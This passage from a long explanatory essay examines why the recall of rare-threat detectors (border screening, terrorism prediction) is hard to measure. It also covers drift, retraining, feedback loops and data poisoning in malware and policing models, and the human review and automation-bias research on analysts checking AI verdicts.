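The border agency would have great difficulty showing that its model's recall was 99%. Suppose it knows of ten past threats, keeps them out of model building, and finds that the model flags all ten. The measured recall is 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval starts at

$$0.025^{1/10}\approx 0.69.$$

A model that catches only 69% of threats would still catch ten out of ten about 2.5% of the time. The agency therefore can't rule out that its model misses nearly a third of threats. It would need 72 cases without a miss to show that recall is at least 95%, and 368 to show that it is at least 99%.

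The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure. If the agency runs the model on a million ordinary travellers, nearly all of them will be harmless, and a rate of 0.1% will produce about 1,000 flags, give or take 60. The agency can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate fairly precisely, even though it learns very little about how many attackers the model will miss.

The shortage of cases is a bigger problem for a system that builds its own models, because the system has to choose between candidates. Suppose it builds 100 models that each really catch 70% of threats and make unrelated mistakes. There is a 94% chance that at least one catches all ten known cases. The system will pick a model with a perfect score, but the 69% limit no longer applies to that model because the system used the test cases to choose it.

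Even several dozen real cases may not be enough to choose between two versions of a model. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested forecasts of whether armed conflict would escalate in five countries. Of 310 cases, 65 escalated. One version of their system predicted 68% of these escalations and another predicted 58%, but Nemkova and Indukuri calculated that a test of this size had only a 7.4% chance of detecting such a difference.

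### Who gets the label "threat"

The confidence interval is valid only if the ten known cases are a random sample of all threats, but they are just the ones that somebody caught. Perhaps all ten people were careless and used stolen passports that were already on a list, while another 90 were more careful and went undetected. If the model catches all ten but only half of the other 90, its true recall is 55%, well below the interval's lower bound of 69%. Adding more cases of the careless kind would narrow the interval but would not remove this bias.

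Some of the labels may also be wrong. Courts have convicted some people of planning attacks, but others are on a list because an investigator found them suspicious. If the agency labels both groups as threats, a model that reproduces investigators' suspicions will look accurate even if many of the people on the list are innocent.

A prevented attack causes a different problem. Suppose officers question a flagged man and let him go, and he never attacks anyone. He may have been harmless, or the questioning may have frightened him into giving up his plan. The agency's records look the same either way, so it can count a successful warning as a false alarm.

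In principle, the agency could find out by leaving some flagged people alone and comparing them with the people it questioned. This would be dangerous and uninformative. If one flag in a thousand is right, leaving 1,000 flagged people alone would give the agency, on average, one real threat to learn from.

### The case against predicting terrorists

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argued that no system could usefully pick out terrorists by searching the whole population's records for suspicious patterns. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, which campaigns for limited government.

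Jonas and Harper did not object to using data to follow leads. By late August 2001, the FBI was looking for two of the future September 11 hijackers, who had obtained driving licences and opened bank accounts under their real names. Other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card. Jonas and Harper thought investigators could have started with the two known men and followed such links to others.

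A search without a known suspect needs a pattern to look for. Companies that detect credit card fraud learn from many thousands of known cases a year, but a major terrorist attack happens only once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently. Some critics argue that searching for anything unusual would be no substitute, because terrorists could defeat it by behaving normally. They say it would produce a flood of false alarms, taking investigators away from real leads and exposing innocent people to surveillance.

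Their main example was a search by Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, shortly after September 11. Asher searched US records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest links to terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. He ended up with 1,200 names, including five of the 19 hijackers. That is a precision of 0.4% and a recall of 26%.

The list was better in one respect than Jonas and Harper acknowledged. Hijackers were about 66,000 times more common on it than in a population of 300 million, which would have been remarkable if Asher had made the list before the attacks. But he made it when the hijackers' background and methods were already known, which is a form of leakage, so the list is not evidence that he could have found the next group.

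A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), calling automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee argued that unless investigators have some idea of what a plot looks like, unusual patterns will have innocent explanations far more often than sinister ones, producing more false leads than any reasonable number of investigators could follow up.

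The committee also compared detecting terrorism with detecting commercial fraud. A bank has large, fairly complete tables of transactions, soon learns which ones were fraudulent, and can clear up a mistake by calling the customer. Information about terrorists is sparse and mostly in free text, video or audio, and the truth about a suspect is rarely available. Linking several databases adds errors.

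The committee still thought it reasonable to look for patterns from earlier attacks, or for steps that a particular kind of attack would require. But it thought officials should use a match only to decide whom to investigate, never as the sole reason for an arrest or a search.

The committee suggested testing the software by hiding invented terrorists, or records based on the real September 11 hijackers, in a large database and checking whether it finds them. The committee considered this test necessary but not sufficient, because a program that fails is not worth using, but one that passes has found either a threat its testers imagined or one that has already happened. It also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes already in use. As Harper (2007) told the Senate in written answers, secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know which programmes use data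 mining, let alone whether they work.

### Looking for the preparations instead

Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security, answered Jonas and Harper in his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted that a single search for a very rare event produces mostly false alarms, but said that real systems search in stages. They start with a group in which threats are more common than in the general population, screen it with little effort, and collect more data only on the people who remain. They can then follow links to confirmed suspects to find some of the people an earlier stage missed.

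According to Taipale, this staged design greatly reduced false alarms in early research and missed almost no threats, though he wanted more research on real systems. Stages also limit the harm to innocent people, since most are screened out before anyone looks at their private records. The benefit still depends on how much the stages differ in the mistakes they make.

Taipale proposed dealing with the lack of examples by looking for preparations for an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. These are much more common than attacks, so a program has more examples to learn from. An agency could also combine several models of different preparations.

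A model of a rare threat can be partly tested on a more common crime linked to it. An agency with 5,000 known cases of passport fraud can measure how well a model detects it. But nearly all of those people wanted to work, travel or steal, and the few who were planning an attack may have used better forgeries. To learn how many attackers the model would catch, the agency still needs known cases of attackers.

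People who work on terrorism warnings describe a similar difficulty. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published interviews with 30 specialists from government, universities and business. One said that the signs which best predict an attack are usually the ones analysts are least likely to observe. Another considered lone attackers harder to detect than groups.

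The most common answer about a group's intentions, mentioned by 21 of the 30, was to pay attention to what the group announces. Islamic State Khorasan, for example, had concentrated its propaganda on Russia for at least two years before it attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. But this example was chosen after the attack, and the police can't tell from two years of threats which building to guard in which week.

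### A more hopeful survey

In *Potential measures for the pre-detection of terrorism*, Gordon, Sharan and Florescu (2017) asked a panel of experts to assess 19 measures for detecting terrorism in advance. They used a Real-Time Delphi survey, in which participants can see the group's answers and revise their own. The results suggested that early detection was possible, especially if agencies used several measures together, and that many attacks could be avoided, though complete protection was unlikely. The main danger was the loss of civil rights, and Gordon and colleagues warned that careless use of such measures could destroy what they were meant to protect.

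A survey like this can show which measures specialists consider promising and what side effects they expect, and it can help a government decide what to test first. It can't measure recall or the false-alarm rate, because the experts don't know how many plots went undetected either. Since participants in a Delphi survey see each other's answers, agreement among 20 of them is weaker evidence than 20 separate judgments.

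The survey is compatible with the National Research Council's conclusion. The surveyed experts judged that some combination of measures could reveal some plots early, while the committee rejected software that identifies terrorists by itself. Both groups expected human intelligence work to remain essential.

### What better models can change

Some of the objections from 2006 and 2008 were about the methods of the time. Free text was then hard to analyse in bulk, but a language model can now turn thousands of reports into inputs for a predictive model. Software may also need fewer real examples. Google's detector for reverse shells learned more from artificial commands than from the 70 malicious ones an expert had collected. False alarms may become rarer, and an agency could confirm this by running the new model on ordinary travellers.

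The lower limit of 69%, by contrast, depends only on the number of known cases and the number caught, so it would be the same for a simple rule, the best model of 2026 or a model that never makes mistakes. If an agency learns of two new cases a year, it will take 36 years to collect the 72 it needs to show a recall of 95%, and attackers will have changed their methods long before then.

Agencies could get more evidence by pooling cases with other countries, although a plot in one country may look different from a plot in another. An agency could also send testers through a border with false papers and count how many the model flags. It would know about every miss, but the result would apply only to tricks the testers had thought of. Neither method reveals how many real attackers have gone unnoticed.

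Jonas and Harper's claim that useful models are impossible is weaker than it was in 2006, but it is still doubtful whether anyone could recognise a useful model. This doubt matters more when software builds the model than when a human analyst does, because software that improves a model by trial and error needs a reliable score after each trial.

### Forecasts of war and terrorism

Recent forecasting studies mostly avoid this difficulty by predicting totals rather than individual plots. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2025), for example, forecasts the number of terrorist attacks worldwide each week and tests the forecasts on about 360 weeks between 2010 and 2016. That is enough weeks to score the forecasts properly, but the police can't use even a correct total to decide whom to investigate.

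The most careful tests concern deaths in armed conflict. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run a public warning system called VIEWS, and invited other researchers to compete with it. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Nobody could have tuned a model to the answers, because the deaths had not yet happened.

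Teams forecast deaths for whole countries or for squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. In past data, 87% of the monthly figures for countries and 99% of those for squares were zero. Each team had to give probabilities for a range of outcomes, because an average can hide a small chance of many deaths. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

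Simple forecasts were hard to beat in two VIEWS competitions. In the earlier one, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. In the newer one, PRIO reported in February 2025 that its own benchmark, which relies on past violence, was leading for both countries and grid squares. One team had used AutoML to choose its inputs and methods, but PRIO did not name it among the leaders.

Models from a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich later did better, coming first among the entries for squares in the evaluation of the live forecasts, according to *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025). They had also beaten the benchmarks in nearly all of the team's tests on the years 2018 to 2023. In those tests, the average error of PRIO's benchmark was about eight times higher in 2022 than in 2020. A forecaster's score for a single year therefore depends heavily on whether a large war is under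 way.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared language models with a simple statistical model at predicting whether deaths would rise more than 30% above their recent level, using 660 cases from 22 countries. The statistical model used 11 facts about recent violence and was not given the country's name. The language models were given only the country's name and the dates. The statistical model had an F1 of 0.40, Llama 3.3 had 0.37, and GPT-4o had 0.33, which is also the score for predicting escalation every time.

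Giving the language models recent event counts lowered their overall scores. Both models are old, and much newer ones got the best results in a 2026 Metaculus forecasting tournament, so Nemkova's figures probably understate what language models can now do.

One group of countries in the study, which included Israel and Iran, had only five escalations in 120 cases. The statistical model caught all five and GPT-4o caught none. With so few escalations, the exact 95% intervals for the share caught still overlap slightly, at 48% to 100% for the statistical model and 0% to 52% for GPT-4o. The statistical model also raised 17 false alarms.

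Nobody knows how much the warnings help, even though the forecasts and death counts are public. The annual report on PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) project names the British, German and Canadian governments as users of the forecasts, but the researchers rarely learn what the governments do with them because of political sensitivities. If a government used a warning to prevent some deaths, the forecast would look too high.

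### Why frequent events are different

The same model's flags are right far more often when threats are common. In the login company's records, one login in a hundred is an attack. With a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 91% of flags there would be right, compared with 0.1% at the border.

Frequent events also make recall measurable. If a company has 200 recent attacks and its model catches 170 of them, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 79% to 90%. That is narrow enough for the company to notice when an update makes the model much worse, and new attacks soon provide another test. Some break-ins still go undetected, but the company can pay testers to attack its network and then compare the alarms with the testers' notes.

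Protest forecasts are easy to check because newspapers usually report protests whether or not anyone predicted them, so evaluators could score EMBERS every month. Conflict deaths are harder to count, but escalation is common enough that Nemkova could show that some forecasts were poor. Nobody could show this as clearly for a model that looks for terrorists.

A model that forecasts frequent events well may still miss rare ones. Hegre and colleagues note that even sophisticated models tend to miss the outbreak of war in previously peaceful places, and EMBERS missed the start of Brazil's June 2013 protests although it forecast many ordinary protests. Likewise, if a security model has caught thousands of stolen passwords, that is weak evidence that it would catch a kind of attack that has happened only twice.

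## What goes wrong when a deployed model keeps changing itself?

New labels for frequent threats arrive every week, and a model that never learns from them gets worse. Google's comparison of a fixed detector with one retrained daily showed this. The decline in performance can be much greater over longer periods.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, measured this decay on about a million Android apps. They trained standard malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, then ran them on later apps without any updates. These are the averages for a detector made of boosted trees:

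| Test apps | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.59 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.47 |

False alarms became rarer while the detector missed more malware, so a security team that judged it by complaints would have thought it was improving. Its F1 score also declined unevenly, falling sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovering for apps from 2019 to 2022, and falling again from 2023 to 2024. On another dataset, F1 dropped from 0.86 to 0.67 and then levelled off. A team therefore can't work out in advance how often to retrain.

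Retraining only when something has changed can save work. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested this on telling malware families apart. The best frozen model averaged 84% accuracy, and the best model retrained on every batch of 50 samples averaged 97%. Retraining only after a drift alarm gave 95% and required 58% fewer models. All three figures are optimistic, because the researchers tuned the models on the test cases. The retrained models also learned from correct labels for samples only slightly older than the test cases, and a security team would rarely have such labels.

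### What drift detectors miss

Some drift detectors compare recent inputs with earlier ones and need no labels. One of Berruz Chungata and colleagues' detectors learns where most of an earlier batch lies, then counts how many new samples fall outside that region. But a change in inputs doesn't always mean the model has got worse. Logins from a new office in Singapore could set off the alarm even if the model that checks logins still caught every attack. The alarm also might not go off if attackers made their logins look more ordinary. In the simulation described in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal.

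Other detectors track the model's errors. A common kind keeps a running total:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-p_0-\delta)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the model gets case $t$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, $p_0$ is the usual error rate, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the usual error rate is 5%, the tolerance is 1 percentage point and the threshold is 12. If the error rate jumps to 30%, $S_t$ rises by an average of 0.24 per case and reaches 12 after about 50 cases.

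A drift detector can't count an error until somebody establishes the right answer. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites delays of ten days to more than two years for malware labels, and a study in which antivirus programs took about 19 days to detect most of the threats. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a one-week delay in labels set alarms back by several steps, and with delays of months or years the alarm never went off during the simulation. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that drift is most likely to go unnoticed during this wait.

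If the delay in labeling doesn't depend on the model or the label, the measured error rate is only out of date. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the rate is also biased if the model's decisions determine which cases get labels. This happens when a security team investigates only alarms.

Even when labels arrive promptly, a detector strict enough to avoid false alarms may miss real changes. *What Changed?* (2026) reports an attempt to tune four common detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanging data. Two still raised them at every setting tried. The other two could be tuned to raise none, but in a standard test one then missed every change and the other missed 60% of them.

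A model's updates to itself can also hide drift from an outside monitor. If the model in the example above recovers after 30 cases, the total reaches only about 7 and then declines, so the monitor raises no alarm. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a collection of decision trees that learns from each case and replaces outdated trees. With a strict threshold, the monitor detected none of 100 sudden changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points. When the researchers blocked tree replacements, it detected 49. With a lower threshold, it missed 8% of changes of about that size but 96% of the largest ones, because the model adapted to those faster.

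Minato and colleagues ran this test on simple artificial data, with every label available at once. *When to Retrain* (2026) found a similar effect with gradual drift. When a model learned from every case, a widely used detector called ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of 27 set-ups.

A missed alarm does little harm if the model really has recovered. But without the alarm, the security team doesn't find out that attackers have changed their methods, or that the model now works differently from the one the team tested. The team could run a frozen copy of the model alongside the live one, since the copy's errors would stay high long enough to set off the alarm.

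### Feedback loops in policing

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records list 11 incidents in the first and 10 in the second. A program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and only patrols add to the records. If the patrols find one crime a day, the count is 21 to 10 after ten days and 376 to 10 after a year. The gap grows without limit, and the program gets no new data on the second district. Its forecasts look accurate, because it predicts crime in the first district and the patrols find some there every day.

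Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this kind of feedback loop in 2016 with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program, which assumes that each crime temporarily raises the risk of more in the same area. Police had recorded 200 times more drug arrests in some parts of Oakland than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016). Estimates from public-health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread than the arrests were. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from the research group behind the study, concludes that the algorithm would have sent police back to communities they were already over-policing. When the simulated patrols found additional crime there, the algorithm favoured those places even more.

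The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not examine the predictions PredPol gave to police departments. The study also assumed that people commit drug crimes near where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* defends this assumption by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. The feedback effect doesn't depend on this assumption, because even representative records become unrepresentative once patrols follow the algorithm.

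In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this feedback mathematically as an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour. A district's chance of getting the patrol is therefore proportional to its recorded crimes, so the patrol doesn't always go to the district with the most.

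When the two districts have equal crime, this rule prevents the runaway gap, but the first district's share of patrols still settles at a random value. If the first district starts with 11 balls and the second with 10, that share ends up between about 32% and 73% in 95 runs out of 100. More patrolling doesn't bring it closer to 50%.

When crime rates differ between districts, the gap in patrols again keeps growing. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with data for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share rose to 100%.

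Residents' reports reduce the error because they don't depend on where patrols go. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, only slightly too many. This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that discards a larger share of the records from places that get more patrols. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in one district and 10 in the other, and find one crime each day. The program discards 90% of the first district's discoveries and 10% of the second's, which leaves nine from each. In simulations, the corrected urn settled on the right shares. With the same correction to its data, PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio. The correction needs at least occasional patrols everywhere, so it would not help in the first example,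 where the second district produces no new records.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies that questioned the assumption about reporting. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and used only victims' reports. Their models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to go to the police. Discarding patrol records can't fix this, because the missing reports were never in the data. Chapman and colleagues spread artificial crime at random over a map, and PredPol still produced clear hot spots within 48 simulated days. When they removed the feedback, the hot spots did not form.

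Evidence from real policing is more reassuring but limited. A 2018 study by Brantingham and colleagues compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. However, the analysts may have had the same biases as the records the algorithm used, and the study did not examine the effects of long-term use.

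Semsar and colleagues then simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. On average, PredPol detected more crime than simpler maps of past hot spots in seven of the eight, and divided patrols most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. They concluded that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of the simpler maps, although on one measure a map based on the latest month of crime changed fastest. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. A city therefore has to test such a loop on its own records to find out whom it would affect.

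### Learning only from flagged cases

The same loop can make a security model worse at detecting particular attacks. Suppose a company faces 100 login attacks from abroad and 100 from the victims' home towns, and its model flags 90 of the first kind and 30 of the second. If investigators check only flagged logins, the records list the 10 foreign and 70 home-town attacks that the model missed as harmless. The next model then trains on data that mislabels 70% of the home-town attacks, and will probably flag even fewer of them. The company would still measure perfect recall, because its records count only the attacks the model flagged.

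In the Oakland urn, where patrols take the place of investigators, this error produced a share of 100% when the correct share was 56.7%. The usual remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases as well. If the company checks 1% of them, each checked case has to count 100 times in training to represent all the unflagged cases.

Random checks take a lot of work when threats are rare. In the first login example, the model missed five attacks among 1,970 unflagged logins, so investigators would have to check about 394 logins for each missed attack they found. At the border, where the model missed one threat among 100 million travellers, random checks would almost certainly find nothing. Checking the most unusual cases, as AI2 does, takes less work but doesn't reveal attacks that look ordinary.

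### Forgetting old threats

Antivirus companies receive hundreds of thousands of new malware samples a day, so retraining a model on everything they have collected soon becomes impractical. If they update the model with only new samples, the changes that help it recognise new malware can make it worse at recognising old malware.

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's answers before and after an update. As much as 3% to 6% of malware went from detected to missed, depending on the model and the method of updating. This could happen even when the average score improved. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 malicious apps, an updated model catches 50 that the old one missed but misses 30 that the old one caught. Recall rises by 2 percentage points, but attackers can use those 30 apps again.

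The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some old samples into each round of training. *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022) tested 11 methods, and only one came close to matching retraining on all the old data. Simply replaying a small share of the old data worked reasonably well. *MADAR* (2025) chooses replay samples to reflect the variety of malware, since a few similar samples would leave out many older kinds.

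Ghiani and colleagues added a penalty for changing answers that the old model got right. With one updating method, the share of malware that the model stopped detecting after an update fell from 3.4% to 1.2% on one dataset, and recall dropped by less than 1 percentage point. On another dataset, that share fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but recall dropped from 85% to 81%. The penalty makes the model more consistent but can also slow its learning about new malware.

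### Training on its own answers

A system can avoid waiting for labels by treating its model's most confident answers as correct and training on them. This works while the model is usually right. When attackers change their methods, the model can be confident and wrong, and training on the wrong answers makes it more confident in them. *ADAPT* (2025) calls this self-poisoning.

DroidEvolver++ is a malware detector that combines several simple models and updates them with labels it generates itself. *MORPH* (2024) reports that drift had already lowered the detector's F1 score, and that these updates lowered it by a further 2.65%.

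The remedy is to have experts label some of the new samples, especially those unlike the training data. In *MORPH*, such labels reduced the damage from self-training, and self-training meant that experts had to provide new labels less often. *Trident* (2026) describes periodic expert labelling as the main defence against drift in malware detection, effective but slow and costly.

### Data poisoning

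Data poisoning means corrupting training data on purpose. A self-updating threat detector is vulnerable to this because some of its data come from the people it is meant to catch. If enough hostile activity is recorded as harmless, later versions will treat it as normal. An adversary could also cause so many false alarms that the security team, or an automatic cutoff, makes the model less sensitive.

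*Machine Learning (In) Security* warns that a system that labels its own data is especially vulnerable, because nobody checks whether the cases the model accepted were really harmless. Sangfor requires people to confirm each new threat partly for this reason.

One policing simulation gives a rough idea of how much false data it takes to change a model. According to Semsar and colleagues, Brantingham added or removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a dataset to imitate biased recording by officers. Adding 10% was enough to noticeably shift the model's parameters, while removing crimes did so only at higher percentages. An adversary who chose which records to falsify could probably do more damage with fewer changes. The malware experiments on forgetting and self-training did not include such an adversary, so their results may be too optimistic for a system under attack.

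A company can limit how much any one account or customer contributes to the training data, though this also slows the model's learning about real changes. It can test each new version on old threats from a trusted source that neither the system nor outsiders can alter. This test would show if the model had begun to accept a known attack, but it could miss poisoning that lets a new attack through.

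### Updating continuously or in tested batches

A system that updates continuously deploys each new version immediately. The alternative is to collect new labels for, say, a week, train a new version, and deploy it only if it still catches a fixed set of old threats.

Suppose labels take 19 days to arrive. Daily updates add half a day to the average wait, and weekly batches with a day of testing add four and a half days. If a new kind of attack occurs 10 times a day and the old model misses all of them, the four extra days lead to 40 more missed attacks. Suppose also that old kinds of attack occur 1,000 times a day, and an untested update makes the model miss 3% of them, or 30 a day, until somebody notices. By the second day, the bad update has caused more missed attacks than the delay would have. Which policy is better depends largely on how often updates go wrong.

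| | Continuous updating | Weekly tested batches |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for protection in this example | 19.5 days | 23.5 days |
| Forgotten old threats | Go unnoticed until an attack succeeds or somebody investigates | The test catches them if it has enough similar cases |
| Wrong or poisoned labels | Take effect at the next update | Take effect after the test, unless they make the model miss a known threat |

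*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a network intrusion detector should deploy every retrained model. A drift alarm shows that traffic has changed, but not that the new model is better than the old one. Testing the new model before deploying it helped when it had learned from much less data than the old one or had to use the old model's input scaling. When the two models were comparable, testing gave no detectable benefit on average. In 13 replays of real traffic in chronological order, always deploying the new model never did worse overall than keeping the old one.

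This is good evidence that frequent updates don't usually do harm. But Fernández-Barrios and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the model correctly lets through. Ghiani and colleagues found that an average can improve even when the updated model misses malware that the old one caught. A test on old threats should therefore list the threats that the new version misses, as well as the total score.

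The test also needs enough old attacks to reveal small losses. If an update makes the model miss 3% of the old attacks it used to detect, a test with 20 old attacks has a 54% chance of showing no loss. With 100 attacks, that chance falls to about 5%. Small losses can also add up if the company compares each version only with the one before it. If each update may lower the detection rate by 2 percentage points, ten updates could lower it by 20, so the company should compare each version with the best earlier result.

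If the company can handle more false alarms, it can avoid some of the delay by deploying the new version immediately and keeping the old one running for a few weeks. The security team receives alarms from either model. The old model still catches threats that the new one no longer detects, and the team can see what the update changed by looking at the cases where the two models disagree.

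## Can human reviewers keep up and catch the errors?

Running an old and a new model side by side protects a company against a bad update but gives the security team more alarms to check. Labelling new samples, checking random cases and testing each new version also take people's time.

People can also catch errors only in what they look at. In the first login example, an analyst who checks every alert will find the 15 false alarms but none of the five missed attacks. The analyst also couldn't tell from the alerts that nearly all the training data came from one office, because every alert could still be correct.

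| What people review | Errors they can find | Errors they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each alert | False alarms | Missed threats, skewed training data |
| Each new model | Old threats that the new version no longer detects, inputs recorded too late | Threats that are absent from the test |
| Each change of data or goal | Wrong labels, missing or poisoned sources, a cutoff that suits the workload rather than the danger | Faults in how the model learns from good data |
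| The system's record over months | Slow decline, feedback loops, reviewers who approve everything | Threats that nobody ever discovers |

### How many hours would review take?

Freitas and Gharib report from Microsoft's internal measurements that an organisation can face up to 232 security incidents a day, and that 51% of them remain unresolved for good. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes for each incident. Reviewing them all would take

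$$232\times 7\times 0.25=406\text{ hours a week,}$$

or about ten people working full time. A team of five could handle 49% of them.

Now suppose the company's detection system also produces five new model versions a week, and a careful review of each takes eight hours, adding 40 hours of work. If the same five people do this work, they will handle 160 fewer incidents a week, and the share left unresolved will rise from 51% to about 61%. For a platform like PatternEx's, with 70 models and weekly updates, reviewing the models would take 560 hours a week, more than reviewing all the incidents would take.

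The figure of 232 is a maximum, and many organisations will have far fewer incidents. Some of the unresolved incidents may have been harmless. Microsoft sells software to automate this work, so it has an interest in showing that people can't do it all. Even so, a company with half as many incidents would need five full-time analysts to give each one 15 minutes.

A team can get through more cases by spending less time on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied a Los Angeles court where creditors ask to win up to 30,000 debt cases a year because the debtor hasn't responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Trained law students spent 14 minutes per case reviewing 188 cases that the court had decided for the creditor. They found that 4% had defects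 serious enough that the creditor should not have won, and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award. The audit doesn't prove that haste caused these errors, but four minutes was clearly not enough to catch them all.

Three people could review 232 incidents a day at four minutes each. A person would then check every incident, but the company might have little idea how many mistakes the reviewers were catching.

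### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured it among professional security analysts, with a Microsoft product that judges whether suspicious emails are malicious. Each analyst reviewed 25 real emails. One group of 56 saw the product's verdicts and explanations, and a control group of 52 did not.

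The agent had judged all the emails in the collection correctly, so Bono added two mistakes to each set of 25. One malicious email carried a "harmless" verdict and one harmless email carried a "malicious" verdict, both with plausible explanations. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "harmless" ones were correct. Analysts earned more for accurate and fast work, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

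| Agent's verdict | Share giving the same answer, verdict shown | Share giving the same answer, no verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly "harmless" | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "harmless" | 46% | 17% |

A false "harmless" verdict from the agent raised the share of analysts who missed a malicious email from 17% to 46%. Part of this increase may be due to the order of the emails, since one group saw the agent's "malicious" verdicts first while the control group saw the emails in random order. The analysts did not simply approve the agent's alarms, as the differences for "malicious" verdicts are small enough to be chance.

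The table also shows that analysts who saw the verdicts made about four mistakes per 25 emails, compared with eight in the control group. Nearly all of this improvement came from fewer false alarms. The verdicts helped analysts recognise some malicious emails but led them to overlook the one with the false verdict, so both groups missed about 0.9 of the five malicious emails in a set.

Microsoft's product closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts don't normally see them. Bono supports this because analysts usually agree with the agent and could spend the time on likelier threats. But 54% of them caught the wrongly cleared email, and nobody can catch one that the software has closed. Suppose analysts reviewed 100 cleared emails, five of them malicious. At about 50 seconds per email, they would need 84 minutes and would find 2.7 of the five, or about one every half hour. A company that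 has suffered a serious phishing attack might well consider that worthwhile.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from the security teams of 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. As the practitioners handed more work to language models, they began to worry less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they relied on the models too much.

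**Identifying aircraft.** In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. The researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, told them it came from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to rely on AI, though the differences are modest and very few participants knew much about it. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

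Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The researchers analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for skill at the task and other differences. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, so they lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

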